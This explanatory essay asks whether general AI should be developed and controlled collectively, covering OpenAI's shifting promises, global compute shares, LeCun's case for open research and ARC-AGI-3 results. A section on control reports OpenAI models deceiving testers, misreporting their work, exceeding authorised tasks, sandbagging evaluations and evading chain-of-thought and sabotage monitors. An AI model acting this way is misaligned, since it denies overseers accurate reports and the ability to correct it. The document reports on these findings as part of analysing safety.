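# Is general AI a shared problem for humanity, and who should control progress towards it?

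## What does it mean to call general AI a shared problem?

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary between developers, and sometimes within one. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but in 2023 described it as systems "generally smarter than humans". Some developers also expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. People disagree about who should do this work and who should direct it. Some see it as a scientific problem too hard for any single group and want researchers everywhere to work on it openly. Others would leave it to a few developers under tight control, because they think the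 knowledge is dangerous or that rivals would use it.

The argument for the open camp runs like this:

1. General AI is an unsolved scientific problem.
2. Hard scientific problems need the whole research community.
3. So the work on general AI should be collective.
4. So control over general AI should be shared too.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued along these lines for open research, and people who want states to found a joint laboratory (a "CERN for AI") often start from similar premises. If general AI is unsolved and hard problems need many minds, it is reasonable to conclude that people should work on it collectively. But it doesn't follow that they should share control. Someone could agree that thousands of scientists should work on the problem and still think that one government should decide when anybody switches on the result. To argue for shared control, the open camp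 needs a further premise, perhaps about fairness or about who bears the risk. A claim to control that rests only on the problem being unsolved also lapses once somebody solves it, which is when control would matter most.

### Knowledge, work, benefits and control

The gap is easy to miss because "shared" can describe at least four things. Shared knowledge means publication, and shared work means joint research. Shared benefits means many people get access to the technology or part of the income from it. Shared control means many people have a say over what developers build and when.

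Knowledge about AI can be shared to different degrees. Open science means publishing methods, data and results so that anyone can check and extend them. Releasing open weights shares less. A developer publishes a model's trained parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, so that others can run and modify the model, but the developer can keep the training data and methods to itself. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) recounts how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and soon released the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can now use Kimi K3, but Moonshot alone chose what to train and when to stop, and it will also choose the next model.

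Laboratories can share the work of a research programme without sharing its results or control over it. Laboratories in ten countries could each do part of the research while a sponsor keeps the results secret, sells the product and decides what comes next.

Many people can benefit from AI without having any say in how it is developed. OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a data release from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Those users can leave for a competitor, but none of them has a vote on the next model. A person can also use a free chatbot every day without receiving any of the company's profits.

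Examples of control on its own are harder to find, but there was a small one in November 2024, when the United States and China agreed not to hand AI the power to decide on nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. Both governments accepted a common limit on one use of the technology, but the agreement did not require them to exchange research, pool their scientists or share revenue.

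*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates four goals that people call "the democratisation of AI": wider use, wider participation in development, wider distribution of profits, and wider participation in governance. Use and profits both fall under benefits here, development corresponds roughly to work, and governance to control. The paper's main point is that these goals sometimes conflict. For example, a developer who widens access may make governance harder. The paper gives governance the principal role because somebody has to settle the trade-offs among the other goals. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes "Democracy Levels", a framework of milestones for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decisions. It counts Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which the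 companies consulted the public, as first steps. Both companies ran these exercises by choice, and the exercises did not give the public a right to decide.

### Who directs the work now

Most control over general AI currently lies with a few frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their main input is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain,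 though the overall scale is clearer. Epoch estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Chinese developers are close behind American ones on some measures. Heffernan cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking built from people's preferences between answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. If the usual Elo scale applies, voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, which is a small lead. He also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the broader American lead is about six and a half months. The institute estimates that the American advantage in training compute should be worth about thirteen months, but that Chinese developers recover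 roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The gap looks larger on cyber tasks, where a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. Europe is much further back. Keynes's *Where is Europe's AI boom?* counts one of the 64 top large language models as European.

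States do not choose what these companies train, but they have a good deal of influence over who gets the chips to do it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States restricts chip sales to China. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. It still forbids the sale of Nvidia's newer Blackwell family. Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying American chips, to build up domestic makers such as Huawei, though it made official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details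 how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

### How much of the world's compute each country has

Writers on AI policy often repeat that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. The Korea Times printed these figures in September 2026 without a source. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives nearly the same split, with the EU at less than 5%, and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch data up to July 2025 and warned readers to treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

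The American and Chinese shares match a count of large computer clusters from the first half of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at around 75% of the clusters' total performance and China at around 15% in March of that year, and Epoch AI published about the same shares for May. So the newspaper's figures for those two countries were reasonable but more than a year old. The European figure has weaker support. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, also puts Europe at around 5%, but as a projection for 2031.

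In a newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported on 27 October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch used customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. It also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of compute is smaller because its companies rely more on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls. The drop from 15% in the earlier estimate to 10% in Epoch's does not prove that China lost ground, because the earlier estimate counted known clusters and Epoch's tracks shipments.

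All these figures concern where the hardware is, but a country that hosts a data centre does not necessarily own or use it. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all the compute Chinese companies can use, including machines they rent abroad, and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That would be about a sixth of Stanford HAI's worldwide total of 17.1 million, although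 the two totals come from separate counts and ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

The best current figures for the location of compute are 72% and about 10%. Ownership and use are probably better indicators of control than location. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so even the developers who decide what to train depend on suppliers that are sometimes their competitors.

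### OpenAI's founding promises

OpenAI began as an attempt to share more than its competitors did. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledged funds. OpenAI (2015) promised to share knowledge, work and benefits. It would share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions and strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and it said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Fortune (2015) took the founders to be reacting against corporate laboratories, which often published their papers but let commercial interests guide the research. The founders offered outsiders no control, however. They wanted OpenAI itself to be the leading institution that would put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

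The Charter followed in 2018; Clark (2018) described it as recently published when testifying to Congress for OpenAI that April. By then the promise about knowledge was weaker. OpenAI wrote that it was still publishing most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It also wrote that it would need "substantial resources" and a place at the cutting edge, since advocacy alone would not be enough. Unusually, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would be a striking act of cooperation, but OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough, so the promise gave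 no one else any control.

The wording in OpenAI's tax filings changed in a similar way. Fortune (2026) reviewed the filings for 2016 and 2017, in which OpenAI described itself as part of a larger community and said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Fortune lists different wording for 2018 and 2019. Willison, a programmer, laid out the statements from 2016 to 2024 as a series of edits and found repeated changes.

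OpenAI has published less since then. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (Stanford HAI, October 2025), four leaders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI complained that OpenAI and other companies increasingly preferred blog posts and product launches to peer-reviewed papers or open-source releases, and that Google DeepMind had introduced six-month embargoes on papers. They have a stake in the complaint, because they run a university institute and were arguing for more university research, but OpenAI had itself forecast in 2018 that it would publish less. OpenAI gave safety as the reason then, while the Stanford leaders blame commercial pressure and competition. Both explanations may well be true.

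OpenAI's corporate structure also changed. In 2023 a non-profit governed the company and could override its for-profit interests, and shareholders' returns were capped. OpenAI presented the cap partly as a way to share the benefits with society. It has since restructured as a for-profit business, and Fortune connects the later changes in its mission statement with that restructuring. Some philanthropic money remains. Altman (2026) says in *Our principles* that OpenAI will use its Foundation's resources for work on AI's risks.

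OpenAI began to talk more about control as the promises about knowledge faded. In 2023 it wanted access to AGI, its benefits and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". In April 2026 Altman, its chief executive, wrote that access for everyone was not enough and that democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI. He did not name any such process or any decision that OpenAI would hand over. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* described the document as, in part, a justification of the company's business decisions. Altman did not promise to publish research, and he called OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, a "misplaced worry". He also did not repeat the promise to stop and assist a rival, though he expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments, international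 agencies and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

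## Is general AI still an unsolved scientific problem?

Yann LeCun has probably made the fullest recent case that general AI is an unsolved scientific problem. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in late 2025 and now chairs his own start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He sets out his technical argument, and the conclusions about secrecy he draws from it, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in *Daedalus*.

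### LeCun's argument

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. LeCun thinks this works for language because the vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. Scientists deal with such problems by ignoring detail. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. LeCun wants AI systems to find abstractions like this themselves and use them to make predictions. His own design, called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), trains one network to reduce an input to its predictable parts and another to make predictions from those parts.

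LeCun also thinks language models are bad at planning. He says planning needs a "world model", which predicts the state of the world at time *t* + 1 from its state at time *t* and a proposed action. A system with a world model can predict the results of many sequences of actions and choose one that reaches its goal. A pure language model just produces one word after another. Newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he regards as a very primitive form of search.

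Some of his scepticism rests on a calculation from an interview reported by IT Home, a Chinese technology news site. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of about three bytes each, or under 100 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which comes to about 115 terabytes. So a four-year-old has received about as much raw data by sight as the largest models receive from text. But each second of vision repeats most of the second before it, so the child's data may contain much less information than the model's. The argument also applies only against training on text alone.

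LeCun concludes that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" before it can match people. Since "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas", he expects such a hard problem to need the entire scientific community, and he rejects the idea that ten people working in secret could solve it. He also thinks secrecy makes research worse, because researchers can fool themselves for years if they don't publish their work for others to try to refute. He adds that good scientists avoid employers who forbid them to publish, and that a student with a good idea but no hardware needs somebody richer to read about it. However, he accepts that companies will keep some know-how to themselves as research turns into products, and that safety or geopolitics might justify publishing less, though this would slow progress.

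The argument about secrecy seems weaker to me than the argument about breakthroughs, one might say on LeCun's own terms.

He criticizes a team of ten, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are far larger and build on decades of published research. He also says that if somebody can solve a problem in secret, it "probably was not that difficult to begin with". This claim is very hard to refute, because he could take any success by a closed laboratory as evidence that the problem was easy.

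LeCun also has a financial stake in the answer. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his startup, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion to pursue his alternative. He held these views long before he had investors, and having a stake doesn't make him wrong, but he is now betting that one private company can make substantial progress.

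### Chollet's complaint about closed research

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of AI tests, made a related complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He said that everyone had shared their best results openly four years earlier, but that OpenAI had ended this, and he estimated that it had "set back progress towards AGI" by "probably like 5-10 years". Chollet was launching a prize of over $1 million with Mike Knoop for beating the first ARC test, and winners had to publish their solutions. Knoop pointed out that the papers on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini gave no technical detail, although open sharing had produced the transformer, the network design both models use. He saw this as a bet that individual laboratories would make the next breakthroughs without the wider community.

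Chollet's figure of five to ten years was a guess made in conversation. He blamed both the end of publication and the excitement over language models, which had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought progress had been faster in 2015 and 2016, with perhaps a thousandth as many researchers, because they explored more directions. But researchers can publish everything and still all work on the same idea. If the rush into language models caused most of the slowdown, more openness would not fix it, and funders would do better to pay for unfashionable approaches.

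Chollet soon had to revise his view of what closed laboratories could do. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5% on the first ARC test in an expensive configuration. Earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. Chollet, whom Willison quotes, called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks as no earlier GPT model could. He had been right that the test needed something new, but a closed laboratory produced it a little over six months after his complaint. OpenAI could draw on public research, including a 2022 paper on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

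### The view that the rest is engineering

LeCun says many people in AI hold the opposite view, that researchers already have the right approach and only need to scale it up. On this view, the transformer, prediction on a huge scale and reinforcement learning (training by reward) are enough, and each generation of models improves because developers make it larger, train it on better tasks and put better software around it. If this view is right, an extra thousand chips at one company may contribute more than an extra thousand scientists elsewhere, and a few rich developers could build general AI without the rest of the field.

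Past benchmarks give this view some support. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, reminded Chollet that two earlier tests, MMLU and MATH, had been intended as tests of AGI, and that models had saturated both within a few years. Scores rose slowly with more compute, then rapidly. Patel asked why the same would not happen to ARC. Chollet thought that the earlier tests had rewarded memorisation and that ARC did not, but he agreed that the question was empirical.

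A more recent example is OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on this newest ARC test even though, according to OpenAI, it had solved a longstanding mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI tripled the scores without a new theory of intelligence by switching on two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that compressed long conversations. In one game where no model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, Sol completed all six.

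### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The games assume only basic knowledge, so a system cannot get far by remembering facts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and that people can solve every game. On each level, the foundation compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the median for the people who finished, so a model that needs a lot of blind trial and error to finish does poorly. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designs its tests to measure how far AI falls short of that.

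When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports two scores from between those dates, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI are both closed laboratories.

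The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a Provider Adapter, which used OpenAI's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and compressing long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. It still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models, but the 99.9% also matters because it shows how much developers can gain from better memory management.

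With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that closed laboratories cannot make rapid progress on a test designed to require new ideas. They support the engineering view less than they might seem to, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI achieved them. It may have scaled up an existing method, or it may have found one of the conceptual breakthroughs LeCun says are needed and kept it secret. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, calls Astra a genuine advance and says that, as a scientist, he is disappointed that so little is known about how it works.

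Astra's notes showed that it turned the games into compact symbolic models, with objects, rules and ordered plans, and then acted on them. LeCun says that language models lack exactly this ability. Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated, though he said that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. LeCun could reply that a few lines of code-like notes about a simple game are far from a model of the physical world, and the test cannot rule that out. ARC Prize itself says that its games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not capture the complexity of the real world.

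OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). ARC Prize was more cautious, saying it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking. Other tests showed a smaller advance. The Next Web reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis initially gave Astra the same score on its broad Intelligence Index as the model it replaced. Astra made up fewer facts but did worse on some tasks in banking support and scientific programming.

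LeCun does not seem to have replied directly to the ARC-AGI-3 result. On 16 September, thirteen days after the launch, he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are "very limited" and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). He was slightly milder in June, when Observer reported him as saying that better language models could be one path, though a slow one. The difference matters because if language models are merely slow, a closed developer with enough money might still reach human-like intelligence first.

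### Is there one problem to solve?

Some researchers would reject the question. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by sixteen researchers for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the field has no agreed problem called AGI. Definitions differ over which tasks count, how much generality is desirable and whose needs matter, even though people who use the term assume they share a goal. These disagreements are partly about values, so experiments alone cannot settle them. For example, OpenAI's public definition concerns economically valuable work, while press reports say that an agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

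Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this vagueness damages the science. When nobody has specified the goal, almost any result can count as progress towards it, and researchers can present a product that scores well on a benchmark as a confirmed hypothesis. They doubt that ARC-style tests solve this problem, since a famous benchmark attracts people who want the top score. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones, spread compute more evenly among them, and let more disciplines and affected communities help choose them. They admit that defining AGI better might avoid some of these problems, but they still expect the word to attract hype and think a single unifying goal conflicts with the variety they want.

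The objection applies to LeCun as well as OpenAI. He dislikes the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, and he uses "advanced machine intelligence" for what animals and people have. The problem is far from solved by his standard, which includes understanding the physical world. But Astra has already overtaken the typical person on ARC Prize's measure of efficiency in small games. The two sides can therefore agree about every result and still disagree about whether the problem is solved.

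Researchers can still study whether a system plans well in a real kitchen, or stays within its instructions, without agreeing on a definition of AGI. But the lack of an agreed definition does make a single yes or no answer unhelpful. It also weakens the argument that general AI should be a common project because it is unsolved, since many separate problems may suit separate research groups. When considering who should control progress, it helps to distinguish understanding intelligence, building capable systems and keeping those systems under control.

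### Understanding, building and control

Understanding intelligence is still an unsolved scientific problem. LeCun lists the workings of the brain among the three great questions of science, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that psychologists and neuroscientists still have no consensus on what intelligence is. AI developers can't fully explain their own systems either, but they have kept improving them, so this gap in understanding gives them little reason to share the work of building these systems.

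LeCun's argument is mostly about building general AI, and this is where the premise has weakened the most. Nobody has shown that current methods will lead to systems that match people across most intellectual tasks, and LeCun may still be right about the physical world. But closed developers are advancing quickly, and no one can now be confident that they will get stuck without outside help.

Control is in a worse state. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) gives the reasons, which The Wall Street Journal first reported. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the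 tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the report did not name, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Free Press Journal).

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task became hard. Jain spoke of a trade-off. Training a model to persist could plausibly also make it more willing to cross a boundary to reach its goal, although OpenAI has not said that this was the cause. The company's tests caught the fault before customers met it, but OpenAI had to shelve the model because it could not yet make it behave well enough, and it had a strong commercial reason to fix the fault if it knew how.

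OpenAI had already reported a different problem with GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release. One of OpenAI's main safeguards is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published with Astra, says that this safeguard has become less reliable. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

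These findings, however, come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, and the company found no sign of secret messages concealed in ordinary text. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is evidence of improvement, but it depends on the developer being able to detect misbehaviour. If a model can underperform on purpose without anybody noticing, a good safety test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. OpenAI says it needs ways to audit models that don't rely on the chain of thought.

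The first premise still holds fairly clearly for control. This is awkward for LeCun, who rests his case on building general AI and takes little interest in the danger (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His point that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas may apply better to control than to building, since the best-funded developers have visibly failed to solve control on their own. An argument from control supports wide collaboration on safety research, but it gives no similar reason to publish the methods that make models more capable.

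## Are hard scientific problems solved sooner in the open?

LeCun expects the whole scientific community to solve hard problems before any closed group does. Sociologists and economists have studied this kind of claim for about eighty years, mostly in fields other than AI. They describe several ways openness can speed up research, some of which also work inside a closed organisation.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of openness in science in a 1942 essay, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*. Scientists, he wrote, treat findings as common property. A physicist who discovers a law may have it named after her, but she cannot stop anyone from using it, and keeping it secret would break the norm. Her reward is recognition, which goes to whoever publishes first, so she has a selfish reason to share the result, but also to say nothing until she is ready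 to publish. Merton's norm therefore applies much better to finished findings than to work in progress.

### Catching errors and reusing results

Outsiders can find mistakes that the original team missed, including expensive ones. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues, 2020) advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model and text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which was four times its size and had used the same compute. A competitor could test OpenAI's reasoning because OpenAI had published it, and every developer could stop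 training models that were too large for their data because DeepMind published the correction.

Reuse matters because a result can be expensive to find but cost almost nothing to copy. Economists call such a result a public good, because one person's use does not use it up and no one can easily exclude others from it. Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), explained why markets fund too little of this research. A company that funds basic research cannot predict which industry will benefit, competitors will get much of the value, and the company cannot easily sell the knowledge. Arrow pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay. If the company keeps the result secret, people who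 could have used it at no extra cost go without.

This is a good argument for public funding and publication, but it does not imply that a well-funded secret project will be slow. Nelson thought that companies with many different products would be more willing to fund basic research, because they were more likely to find a use for the results. A developer that expects general AI to be useful in every industry is an extreme case of this. The market may underfund many kinds of AI research, but it is hard to argue that it underfunds the attempt to build general AI.

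### Duplicated work

Secrecy also makes people solve the same problem twice. In the early 1970s, James Ellis and Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept the work classified until 1997, so it made very little difference to anyone, even though it came first by several years. American academics reinvented the method and published it in 1976 and 1977, and their version went on to secure commerce on the internet.

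The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained how open researchers avoid this waste without anybody directing them. In *The Republic of Science* (1962) he imagined a group of helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, almost nothing fits. If each works alone on a full copy of the puzzle, the group does little better than its best member. A central director who approved every move would reduce the group to the speed of one person. Polanyi's solution was for everybody to work on the same puzzle in sight of the others, so that when one helper fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. Publication lets scientists work this way, because they can see what others have done and choose their next problem accordingly.

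### Searching in parallel

The simplest case for involving many groups is a matter of probability. Suppose that *n* groups work on a problem independently and each has a probability *q* of solving it. One group fails with probability 1 − *q*. Since the groups are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.05, a problem that would defeat nearly every individual group is likely to fall to a large field.

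| Independent groups | Chance that at least one succeeds | Gain from adding one more group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 92% | 0.4 points |

Under the formula, fifty secret laboratories have the same 92% chance as fifty open ones, provided that their attempts are equally good and equally independent. Openness matters when a solution needs more than one idea, as in Polanyi's jigsaw. Suppose it needs two, and each group has a 5% chance of finding each of them. A group working alone has a 0.25% chance of finding both, so the chance that at least one of fifty isolated groups succeeds is only about 12%. If the groups share what they find, each idea has to be found only once, and the chance rises to 92% squared, or about 85%.

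But sharing can also destroy the independence that the formula depends on. If fifty groups read the same papers and settle on five approaches, and all the groups on one approach succeed or fail together, the field has in effect made five attempts and its chance falls to 23%. Chollet was describing this problem when he complained that language models had drawn everyone away from other ideas. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) found the same trade-off in a programming contest on a computational biology problem. Contestants who could see one another's intermediate solutions improved the existing approaches efficiently, but experimented less and searched a narrower range of methods than contestants who saw nothing until the end.

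The formula is also a poor guide when one experiment costs billions, because *q* then depends on how much each group can spend. Suppose a budget of $10 billion could pay for one attempt with a 30% chance of success. Ten groups with $1 billion each would need about a 3.5% chance apiece to match it. If the experiment barely works at a tenth of the scale and each group's chance is 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is less than 10%. This may be true of a large training run, but it isn't true of a new training method that a student can test on a few chips.

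### Genes, mice and the First World War

Economists have found a few episodes in which access to knowledge changed for reasons that had little to do with its quality. The cleanest example may be the race to sequence the human genome. Celera, a private company, sequenced some genes before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. It charged companies for access and restricted redistribution until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which it had done for all of them by 2003. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) compared about 1,700 of these genes with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. By 2009, about 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, against about 5% of the others. Celera's genes might by chance have been less promising for research, so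 Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they were public. They still lagged behind the other genes years later, although the restrictions had lasted two years at most.

Ownership by itself may do less harm than this suggests. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found no important difference in later research, possibly because a patent application makes the sequence public, whereas Celera restricted access to its data.

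*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) examines what happened when academics gained freer access to two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled the techniques and put conditions on academics who used them. In 1998 and 1999 the American National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that lifted most of these conditions. The study compared citations to papers describing the affected mice with citations to papers on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Follow-on research increased significantly, and most of the increase came from people taking the mice in new directions. Access to a shared tool therefore seems to have made research more diverse. This partly eases the concern about herding, although contestants do converge when they can see a rival's half-finished solution.

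Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied a much larger disruption. From 1914, the First World War and then a boycott of German and Austrian scientists cut scientists on the Allied and Central sides off from each other's research. The study compared how output changed for scientists who had relied mostly on foreign research and those who had relied mostly on research from home. Relative to the second group, the first published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Losing access to the best research did the most damage, with output falling twice as much for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of papers as for those who had depended on the top 3%.

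All three studies found that restricted access slowed later work. But they mostly measure what people did with existing knowledge, and none compares how fast open and closed groups reach the same goal. They are better evidence that secrecy slows a field down than that a closed group will reach a goal later than an open one.

### What closed projects have in their favour

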